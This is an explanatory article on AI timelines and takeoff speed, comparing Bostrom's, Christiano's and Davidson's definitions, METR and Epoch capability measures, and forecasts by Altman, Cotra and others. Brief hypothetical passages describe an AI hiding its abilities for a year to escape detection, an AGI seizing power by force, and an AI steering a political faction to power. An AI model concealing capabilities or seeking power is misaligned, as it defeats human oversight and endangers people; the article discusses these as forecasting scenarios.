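# Slow AI takeoff with short timelines

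## Timelines, takeoff and their four combinations

Short timelines with slow takeoff is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) will match human experts within about ten years, then take years more to reach far greater ability. This view combines two predictions that are easy to confuse. A timeline is a prediction of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Takeoff is the later progress from roughly human ability, or from automating part of human work, to something far beyond human ability. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, likewise uses timelines to describe when powerful AI arrives and takeoff speed to describe what happens afterwards.

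An answer about timelines leaves the speed of takeoff open, and vice versa. Someone may be sure that AI will match human professionals by 2030 but have no idea whether it will surpass them by the end of that year or in the 2050s. Someone else may think that the first such system will improve itself beyond recognition in a month, but decline to guess which decade this will happen in.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time it takes to get from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, starts from that definition in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, but warns that "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" are both imprecise terms. From here on, a slow takeoff is one that lasts years, and a fast takeoff is one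 that lasts weeks or months. Researchers have also proposed several other ways to judge whether a takeoff is slow.

### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as human professionals. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at essentially all of that work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A system that automated only scientific research might transform the world without being able to do a lawyer's job, and an AGI that cost more to run than the professionals it matched might change little for some years.

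Usage is looser than this. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", a phrase that specifies no test, and treats the first AGI as one point on a continuum of intelligence. If ability does rise along a continuum, the date of AGI depends a good deal on which point a forecaster counts as AGI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, mostly avoids the term because experts use it so differently. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), she prefers "human-level AI", which sounds vaguer and so prompts readers to ask "human-level at what?"

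A hypothetical forecaster in late 2026 thinks that AI will handle most office tasks that take a person a day in 2028, do all cognitive work as well as professionals in 2033, and be superintelligent in 2036. If she calls the 2028 system AGI, she has a two-year timeline and an eight-year takeoff. If she reserves the term for the 2033 system, she has a seven-year timeline and a three-year takeoff, even though she expects exactly the same world. A weak enough definition of AGI can therefore turn many forecasts into short timelines with slow takeoff. Cotra thinks something like this happens in practice. In her view, people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of it, which exaggerates the length of the takeoff they expect.

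Published forecasts raise the same difficulty. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* contrasts two of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, has a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. They surely disagree about the pace of progress, but part of the gap may come from their different milestones, since a "country of geniuses" could exist while people still held many remote jobs.

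### The two-by-two table

Timelines can be short or long and takeoff can be slow or fast, which gives four combinations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this table in 2023 when he wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines with slow takeoff. The dates below are invented.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | AGI in 2028, superintelligence in 2034 | AGI in March 2028, superintelligence in June 2028 |
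| Long timelines | AGI in 2050, superintelligence in 2060 | AGI in March 2050, superintelligence in June 2050 |

AGI can arrive early without superintelligence also arriving early. AGI in 2028 with a six-year takeoff leads to superintelligence in 2034, and so does AGI in early 2034 with a three-month takeoff. The world has human-level AI and nothing much stronger for six years in the first case and three months in the second.

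People in the slow column can all say "AGI in 2028, and gradual change after that" and still expect very different futures. Cotra suspects that many who do not worry about an AI catastrophe expect AGI very soon but think it will transform the physical world only much later, if ever. Some of them see AGI as the next innovation that keeps economic growth at 2% a year, or perhaps adds half a percentage point. Cotra describes these sceptics' position as one with no takeoff at all. Researchers who call their own view "slow takeoff", however, may expect the world to become unrecognisable within a few years of AI automating science.

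Timelines and takeoff speed are also not independent. Cotra holds the date of fully automated science fixed when she compares takeoff views, but she remarks that someone who expects a slower takeoff probably also expects that first milestone to come later. If she is right, anyone who expects short timelines and a slow takeoff needs to argue why the two should go together.

The table also does not show whether progress is smooth. Progress is continuous when it makes no large jumps above its earlier trend, even if it is very fast. CeSIA treats speed as a measure of how quickly AI becomes superintelligent and continuity as a measure of surprise. A three-month takeoff could follow an accelerating curve that forecasters had predicted, while a ten-year takeoff could include one unexpected discovery that supplied half the gain.

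### How "short" has shifted

A forecast of advanced AI within 20 years once counted as a short timeline. Toner recalls that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people with short timelines argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come within, say, 30 years. She cites a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to justify the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Cotra similarly recalls that a decade ago, one side thought AGI was more than a century away and the other thought it was plausibly 20 years away. Today, she writes, even people relatively sceptical of existential risk from AI often expect AGI in five or ten years, and some think it has already arrived.

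According to a bibliographic summary of Toner's essay, current timelines range from three years among industry leaders to twenty among traditional sceptics. Forethought cites Erdil's forecast of 2045 as an example of long timelines, but people who predicted dates about that far away were once considered radical.

This shift may be limited to certain groups. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that long timelines have become short among people in the tech circles Toner knows, and described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them and answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter allowed that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but added that technologists might not know the latest physics and might underestimate the job. From here on, "short" means within about ten years, and each use names the milestone it refers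 to.

### Two measures of progress

AGI and superintelligence do not exist yet, so arguments about the speed of progress rely on measurements of existing models. Two frequently cited measurements are the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, bases the time horizon on how long tasks take people. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers proposed it because scores on standard tests are a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR assembles more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. It then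 runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. When the horizon doubles, the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person twice as long as before, whether the horizon grew from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

The predicted chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness of the curve. Setting that chance to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/β). With β equal to 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. METR (2026) points out in a note on the measure's limitations that the two horizons are therefore not fully independent estimates. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, its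 80% horizon can even fall, because the fitted curve flattens.

The name "time horizon" misleads people because a two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who lack an established employee's background, and found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Nor does succeeding "half the time" mean that an agent has an even chance on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

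The choice of tasks also affects time-horizon estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. The enlarged set still could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next revision that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a report in MIT Technology Review, the revision added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

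The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, into a single score for each model (41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*). A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models score near 100%, so the index links easy benchmarks to hard ones through models tested on both. The method comes from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who sat different exams. Under the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. It then rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude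 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

How much one ECI point raises a test score depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI compares two equally difficult benchmarks. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. By the formula, one ECI point adds about five percentage points on ARC-AGI and two on WeirdML when a model scores near 50%. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. The index shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks it is built from, and Epoch acknowledges that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks. Old ECI scores may also shift slightly as new results come in.

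Epoch intends the scale to be linear, so that a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When it launched the index, about five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. As long as that relationship holds, a model series that gains the same number of points every year also doubles its horizon at regular intervals. This progress is a straight line when plotted in points and an exponential curve when plotted in hours, but neither plot is more "gradual" than the other. A change of pace is more informative than the shape of the line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists among its uses the detection of sudden accelerations, such as might follow if AI began to automate AI research. Neither scale has a defined threshold for AGI or superintelligence.

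Three questions remain about the view that combines short timelines with slow takeoff. The first is what the view claims, once its holder has specified a milestone and how slow the takeoff would be. The second is whether its two parts are compatible, since whatever brings AGI early might also speed up what follows. The third is what would count as evidence for or against it, since models can improve in small steps before either a slow or a fast takeoff.

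## What counts as a slow takeoff

Researchers can agree on every date in a forecast and still disagree about whether it describes a slow takeoff, because they measure takeoff over different periods and in different units. Bostrom counted the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on how quickly the world economy accelerates. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counted the years from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it.

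### Bostrom: from human level to superintelligence

According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Oxford researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord call a takeoff slow if it lasts years or decades, and fast if it lasts months, weeks or days. A five-year takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition but slow by theirs.

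Measuring how long a takeoff lasts also requires defining its start and end. Bostrom described several thresholds. Machine intelligence passes human level, then reaches a "crossover" after which AI supplies most of the effort that improves it. Later a single system matches all of human civilisation, and later still it becomes what he calls strong superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt and Ord allow a different end point, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work, which could come years after AI far exceeds people in ability. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared Bostrom's categories with Christiano's test and said the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

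### Christiano: a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano avoided these thresholds by looking only at world output. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. World output now doubles about every 25 years, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his account of Christiano's debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A slow takeoff therefore includes a period in which the economy grows much faster than it does today but has not yet reached its fastest pace.

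The word "complete" means that the four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. Without this requirement, nearly every takeoff would count as slow, because output at least doubles over any four years that include a one-year doubling, unless it shrinks during the rest of that period.

To double in four years, output has to grow by an average of 18.9% a year, because 2^(1/4) is about 1.189. The growth need not be steady. For example, three years of 3% growth multiply output by 1.093, and growth of just over 83% in the fourth year completes the doubling.

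| End of year | Steady growth | Late burst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118.9 | 103.0 |
| 2 | 141.4 | 106.1 |
| 3 | 168.2 | 109.3 |
| 4 | 200.0 | 200.0 |

If output doubles again in year five, both paths count as slow takeoffs. On the steady path, people have had four years of growth at about six times the normal rate. On the other path, the economy looked ordinary for three years, so people have had one year of warning, or perhaps less, because statisticians publish the figures with a delay.

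Christiano's remark about eight-year and two-year doublings closes much of this loophole. On the late-burst path, the first two-year doubling covers years four and five. If output had been growing at 3% all along, it rose by only 27% in the eight years before that, so the path fails the companion test. If growth starts at 3% and never falls from one year to the next, passing both tests takes at least three years of faster growth before the first one-year doubling. Annual growth of 30%, 30% and 50% would be enough.

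The same arithmetic makes a slow takeoff harder to reconcile with some short timelines. If the first one-year doubling came in 2031, output would have to double between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030 for the takeoff to count as slow, whether growth was steady or concentrated at the end. But the test doesn't include a date for AGI, so a forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 can still expect a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense if she thinks the first one-year doubling will come well after AGI, perhaps because factories and power stations take years to build.

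Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* restates the test as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then eight, then two, then one, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. His rule is slightly stricter than Christiano's, because a four-year doubling followed immediately by a one-year doubling passes Christiano's test but has a ratio of 4, which Davidson counts as fast.

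The Industrial Revolution falls between slow and fast by Davidson's rule. In the historical estimates he uses, the doubling time of world output was 223 years in 1820, 83 years in 1870 and 33 years in 1913, so the ratios between successive doubling times are 2.7 and 2.5. Every ratio since then has been below 2. The agricultural revolution may have had a ratio above 4, so a fast takeoff by this measure would have at most one precedent in economic history.

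### Davidson: from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Davidson's main measure of takeoff is based on what AI could do rather than what the economy produces. He defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. Much of a plumber's work qualifies, since he has to interpret what he sees and hears, choose a plan and decide on each action as he goes, but the physical labour does not.

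Tasks count in proportion to what people earned by doing them in 2020:

weight of a task = (total pay for the time people spent on it) / (total pay for all work)

An hour of a surgeon's work therefore counts for more than an hour of filing. If AI could do a million kinds of low-paid task but no well-paid ones, its percentage would stay low.

AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the necessary engineering and changing their workflows, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. It can "automate" the task if there is also enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI can automate email only once it could write more than a billion equally useful ones a day. The definition concerns what companies could do, so they need not have replaced anybody.

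Davidson admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thinks AI might pass 5% through a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, and might already have transformed the world by the time it reaches 50%. In the Open Philanthropy summary, he says AI at the 20% mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output. The world produces about $100 trillion a year, about half of that pays for labour, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion.

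Davidson stops counting at AGI, which is about where Bostrom starts, so they measure consecutive periods. Davidson chose the earlier one because he thinks the bigger disagreement is about how AI gets from hugely useful but below human level to human level. His best guesses are three years from 20% to 100% and less than a year from AGI to superintelligence. If slow means lasting years, his forecast is for a slow takeoff over the first period and a fast one over the second.

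The percentage of cognitive tasks that AI could perform is hard to measure. The economy keeps producing new tasks, and AI will add more, but Davidson's weights stay fixed at their 2020 values. He also leaves out the cost of running the AI, because he thinks that once AI can do a task it will probably do it more cheaply than a person. But he concedes that the first systems able to do valuable work might be very expensive, in which case the percentage could reach 100% some time before companies wanted to replace any workers.

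### Gradual progress can still be fast

All three definitions concern how fast progress is, not whether it is continuous. After reading Davidson's report, Scott Alexander illustrated the difference with Mount Everest. Its face is continuous, since every point is almost level with the points a millimetre away, but it is still very steep. Alexander had been calling the kind of takeoff Davidson models "slow". In that model, AI improves without jumps but still goes from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it in a few years.

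Christiano's test comes closest to measuring continuity because it requires an intermediate stage. But the late-burst path passes the test's main version even though its growth jumps from 3% to 83% in a single year. A regular path can also fail, for example if the growth rate multiplied by six each year, from 3% to 18% to 108%. A forecaster who knew the rule could predict every step, but output would double in one year without having doubled in the four years before.

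People can notice a sudden change in AI even when its ability grows smoothly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this argument of Yudkowsky's with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while people can measure it only vaguely. When it goes from 5 to 15, researchers publish a minor paper about a better benchmark score, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Ability tripled in both years, and someone who later found the right measure would draw a smooth curve. Yudkowsky also expects real jumps in ability, but this argument does not depend on them.

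### Capability and economic effect

Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the growth of AI's abilities, from impact takeoff, the growth of its effects on the world. His 20%-to-100% measure applies to capabilities takeoff, and Christiano's test applies to impact takeoff. A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either one can be slow while the other is fast.

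AI's capabilities can take off quickly while its economic impact takes off slowly. For example, AI might go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in six months, but regulation and safety worries could keep companies from using it, with these obstacles easing only over several decades. Impact can also take off faster than capabilities if more advanced AI is quicker to adopt. An early system might take a company five years to install, while a later one could install itself in a week, so several years of progress in ability would reach the economy almost at once. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation prevents nearly all economic impact until an AGI with its own goals suddenly takes power from humanity by force.

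Physical limits can also keep output from growing as fast as AI ability. In the growth model that Davidson uses, unlimited cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold if machinery, buildings and technology stayed as they were, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might therefore fall well short of doubling output. AI's economic effects may also differ from its effects elsewhere. Davidson suggests that a shortage of equipment might hold back technological progress but still leave whoever controlled AGI with a huge military advantage.

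Davidson thinks the speed of AI's impact probably matters more than the speed of its capability gains, but he trusts forecasts of impact less because they need extra assumptions about regulation, equipment and adoption. He also warns in his *Takeoff speeds report* that capability measures are hard to track and risk resting on "made-up concepts" that come from an economic model and correspond to little in reality. By contrast, statisticians already estimate world output every year.

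### Three invented paths

The three paths below are hypothetical and assume there is enough computing power to run AGI widely as soon as it exists. Davidson gives no cut-off in years for his main measure, so here a period of years counts as slow and one of months as fast.

| | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | 2027 | January 2030 | 2027 |
| AI could automate 100% (AGI) | 2035 | June 2030 | 2035 |
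| Superintelligence | Four days after AGI | 2055 | 2042 |
| Growth in world output | 3% a year to 2030, 19% a year to 2035, then doubles in 2036 | 3% a year to 2030, 19% a year to 2055, then doubles in 2056 | 3% a year to 2042, then doubles in 2043 |
| By Davidson's measure | Slow (eight years) | Fast (five months) | Slow (eight years) |
| By Bostrom's categories | Fast (four days) | Slow (25 years) | Moderate (seven years) |
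| By Christiano's test | Slow | Slow | Fast |

On path A, companies use AI more and more for eight years, and the economy accelerates well before AGI. Once human-level AI arrives, a government would have four days to study it before anything stronger existed. On path B, AI goes from useful to human-level within six months but does not reach superintelligence for a generation, perhaps because further progress needs experiments that cannot be sped up.

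On path C, governments forbid most commercial uses of AI until 2042. AI researchers see 15 years of steady progress, but the growth statistics show nothing unusual until after superintelligence exists. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the seven years after AGI slow, while Bostrom would call them moderate. The whole takeoff is fast by Christiano's test.

All three paths have short timelines, reaching AGI by 2036, and each is a slow takeoff by at least one definition, but they offer very different chances to prepare. A forecaster who uses only the label "slow takeoff" leaves unclear whether the slow part comes before or after AGI, and whether anyone outside the AI industry would notice it.

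### Why Christiano chose output, and what it misses

Christiano chose world output as his measure because he cared about the state of the world when very powerful AI arrives. He thought the main disagreement about takeoff concerned the period before such AI, not what it would do afterwards. If weaker systems have already doubled the economy in four years, the most powerful ones will arrive in a visibly changing world where governments and the public already take AI seriously, whereas if the economy is still growing at 3% a year, the world will be much as it is now. Davidson adds in the *Takeoff speeds report* that output correlates with military power and technological progress. He also expects growth to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI or a comparable breakthrough, so he would attribute most of any acceleration to AI if there were no other obvious cause.

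However, total output is a poor measure of very uneven progress. For example, an economy might produce one fixed basket of goods, with half the cost coming from things AI can make cheaper. If those things become ten times cheaper, the cost of a basket falls from 100 to 55, and the same resources produce about 1.8 times as many baskets. If they become 10,000 times cheaper, the cost falls to just over 50, and output still doesn't quite double. This enormous further advance in AI adds only about 10% to output because the other half of the basket now accounts for nearly all of the cost. The effect would be weaker in reality because consumers would change what they buy, but Davidson expects something similar, with automated tasks earning a smaller share of world output once AI has made them cheap.

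Yudkowsky gave two other reasons why smooth progress might not show up in growth figures. Regulators can delay useful technology for years, but a dangerous AI would not need a licence. Self-driving cars, for example, could become practical a few years before a catastrophe and not reach the roads in time to affect output. An AI could also hide its abilities. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI that wants to destroy humanity. It has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months and expects to need 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to spend a year appearing less capable than it is. Growth is then lower than it could be, and people miss the warning that Christiano's test was supposed to provide.

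Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose critique of GDP measures Davidson cites, argued that we should watch for the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, rather than for changes in economic output. New AI abilities would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but not necessarily the same abilities or after the same delay. AI may not speed up the whole economy until it is cheaper than the workers it replaces and companies have built factories and displaced established competitors. Before then, a single system that cost a million dollars a day to run might be clever enough to guide a political faction to power.

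Kokotajlo used European conquest as a historical example. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output was still close to its ancient trend. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. In his view, who would dominate the world was largely settled before economic growth became unusual. But he granted that with AI, economic acceleration could come first. If either order is possible, a four-year doubling does not guarantee that people could still change the outcome while it was happening.

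Kokotajlo proposed calling a takeoff slower the more these five conditions hold before the first major point of no return: smaller AI failures give people something to learn from, the leading systems differ from one another, many people worry about the risk, several projects share the lead, and the world is already changing in strange ways. He accepted that nobody could score these conditions precisely, and preferred a vague definition of what matters to a precise definition of something else. His proposal has another drawback. People often value a slow takeoff because they expect it to bring warnings and wider concern about risk. Including those benefits in the definition makes that expectation true by definition, and leaves open whether a takeoff lasting years would bring them.

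## What people mean by short timelines with incremental improvements

The phrase "short timelines with incremental improvements" has no fixed definition. "Incremental" can describe how much each new model improves on the last, how quickly AI's abilities grow overall, or how quickly society changes as a result. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* complains that discussions sometimes confuse faster progress in AI models with its social and economic effects. Davidson calls the first capabilities takeoff and the second impact takeoff. "Slow takeoff" isn't much more precise in everyday use. CeSIA describes it as gradual improvement over "months or years", but Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call a takeoff of months fast. The term can also refer to a release strategy rather than a forecast. After OpenAI launched GPT-4, Pirate Wires (2023) concluded that Altman was trying to engineer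 a slow takeoff.

People use "short timelines with incremental improvements" to make at least four different claims. Some expect a series of steps to lead to AGI soon and a transformed world soon afterwards. Some expect superintelligence to bring a series of disruptions rather than a single upheaval. Others see the small size of recent upgrades as a sign that progress is slowing. And some expect AGI soon but think it will take decades to change the world, if it ever does.

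### AGI soon and a changed world soon after

In June 2025, *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) declared that the takeoff had started and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. Altman wrote that agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived that year, systems that could work out new insights would probably follow in 2026, and robots able to do tasks in the real world might come in 2027. In the 2030s, he wrote, people would still love their families and swim in lakes, but intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant". He found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035.

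Altman's argument that this will feel gentle depends partly on the shape of the curve. He wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is one smooth curve. If some measure of ability doubles every year, the coming year always adds twice as much as the past year did, so progress looks the same from every point on the curve. But that would also be true if ability doubled every month, so the curve's shape doesn't show whether people can cope with the pace. Altman's claim that they will cope relies on his separate belief that people can adapt to almost anything.

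Altman also gave reasons to expect progress to speed up. Scientists were already telling OpenAI that AI had made them two or three times more productive, and he thought the most significant use of advanced AI might be faster AI research. Fortune (2025) noted that he meant researchers using AI to build better AI, not AI rewriting itself unaided. Altman called this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also described other feedback loops. AI's economic value pays for more data centres, and once people have built the first million humanoid robots, those robots might build the rest. He wrote that if researchers could do a decade's work in a year, or even a month, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different. A decade's work in a month is a 120-fold speed-up, which would be hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff under most definitions.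 Altman was more definite about how the transition would feel than about how long it would take.

Altman's own forecasts have also changed, so the date matters when citing him as a believer in slow takeoff. When Metz (2023) profiled him for the New York Times in *The ChatGPT King Isn't Worried, but He Knows You Might Be*, he was predicting a "very slow takeoff". At a conference in late 2024, covered by the journalist Alex Heath, he still expected "a long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence. By September 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he thought that in another couple of years AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries that humans could not make on their own, which he said he would start to regard as superintelligence. In early 2026 he expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*.

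Sam Altman said in July 2026 that we were now in the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's use of the word. Kurzweil meant an unmistakable break in which machine intelligence overtakes humanity and technological progress becomes unpredictable. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. In Altman's version, the singularity begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. His claim is hard to refute because each new ability can count as further evidence that the singularity has arrived.

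### A series of disruptions

In *From AGI to ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe a similar picture more cautiously. They ask how AI might develop after AGI, whenever that arrives. If AI progress keeps accelerating, they argue, AGI might not cause a single step change. Society might instead go through a series of transformations as AI brings breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another. They expect a series because AI would keep improving after AGI, not because each change would be small.

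Their definitions put AGI and superintelligence unusually far apart, which by itself would lengthen a forecaster's estimate of how long takeoff will take. They define AGI as AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that does the work perhaps ten times faster. An AI that only matched human experts at everything would fall between the two.

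Genewein and colleagues describe four routes across this gap: more computing power, new kinds of AI, large groups of AGIs working together, and AI that improves AI. The third route fits the word "incremental" especially well. If individual models stopped improving at human level, companies could still use more computing power to run more copies, perhaps millions within a few years. A large enough organisation of these copies might surpass any human organisation, even if none of the copies were a genius.

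Much could change even if the most advanced AI systems gained no new abilities. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold each year, because chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar and algorithms become about three times as efficient. At a fourfold annual fall, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten. They call the spread of such cheap mental labour "Cognitive Industrialization". They concede that costs might fall more slowly if useful work came to require much larger models, or if AI research used up the extra computing power.

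The expensive feats that Genewein and colleagues imagine becoming cheap include a 2026 OpenAI proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in a single batch. Given these results, Altman's prediction that 2026 would bring systems with novel insights looks sound, at least in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues describe some of the other results on their list only as candidates.

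They are much less sure about the pace of progress beyond AGI. With low confidence, they think AI will probably either stall before AGI or pass "relatively smoothly" from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. This judgement sets aside the possibility of an intelligence explosion, which they cannot rule out and which could make the transition quick. They also consider an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained on human ideas cannot form fundamentally new ones. To get past it, AI might have to learn from physical experiments, which would limit its progress to the speed of laboratory work. They write that superintelligence within "the next decade or two" cannot easily be dismissed.

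### Small upgrades as a sign of fading progress

People also call improvements "incremental" to suggest that AI progress is slowing down. In Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), the journalist Shakeel Hashim described a year of debate about whether it was, but named nobody who thought so. He agreed that the advances of 2025 had been more incremental than earlier ones, but argued that together they amounted to something huge. In a year, METR's 50% time horizon for the best model it had tested rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes. Six upgrades of about 27% each would produce the same gain, and each could have seemed unremarkable.

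Hashim thought most people missed this progress because they had no use for it. Existing models could already suggest a film or name the oldest president, and OpenAI was reportedly finding that further improvements made little difference to the average ChatGPT user. The clearest advances were in coding agents, which most people, including most journalists and policymakers, never use. He worried that people who could not see the pace of progress would not prepare for it.

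He has good evidence against the claim that AI progress had faded across the board. It is weaker evidence about abilities outside software, since METR's tasks are mostly technical. *Lossy self-improvement* takes a position between the two. It expects a year or more of rapid progress at the cutting edge, but treats as uncertain which tasks language models will master next beyond coding and operating a computer through text commands.

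Fading progress is also hard to reconcile with short timelines unless AGI is almost here already. If AI stops improving before it matches human experts, AGI comes later or not at all. A few people did think in late 2025 that AGI was that close. Hashim quoted commentators who said that Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's coding tool, was already AGI, a claim he considered an overstatement.

### AGI soon and a changed world much later

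Planned Obsolescence describes sceptics who expect AGI soon but real-world transformation only in the distant future. To clarify the disagreement, Cotra asks readers to imagine that in mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years' worth of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, these fields would make in each calendar year.

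On the fast-takeoff view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, then creates technologies within months, weeks or even days that would have taken people centuries. On the slow-takeoff view, AI must also automate the physical work behind its own improvement, such as making chips, so change is more gradual and shows up in the physical world sooner, though it still takes only years. The sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or think AI will merely keep it from stagnating. These differences matter for policy because a country with a six-month lead in AI might gain a centuries-long lead in weapons technology on the fast view, but perhaps only a few months' lead on the sceptics' view.

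Cotra doesn't name anyone who holds the sceptical view. Altman came close to its wording in 2024, when he said AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", but he also expected growth to speed up and superintelligence to follow. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, fits the view better. He accepts that AGI is already here in one sense and still expects the economy to take decades to adapt.

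### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out their view in the essay "AI as Normal Technology". Their view does not depend on AGI being near, because the delays they describe come after a capable model is invented. Narayanan uses "normal" to mean that AI will spread through the economy much as earlier powerful technologies did, and he compared AI with the Industrial Revolution in a keynote published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). The name causes confusion, however, and Genewein and colleagues take it to mean that AI's impact will be no larger than that of the internet or smartphones.

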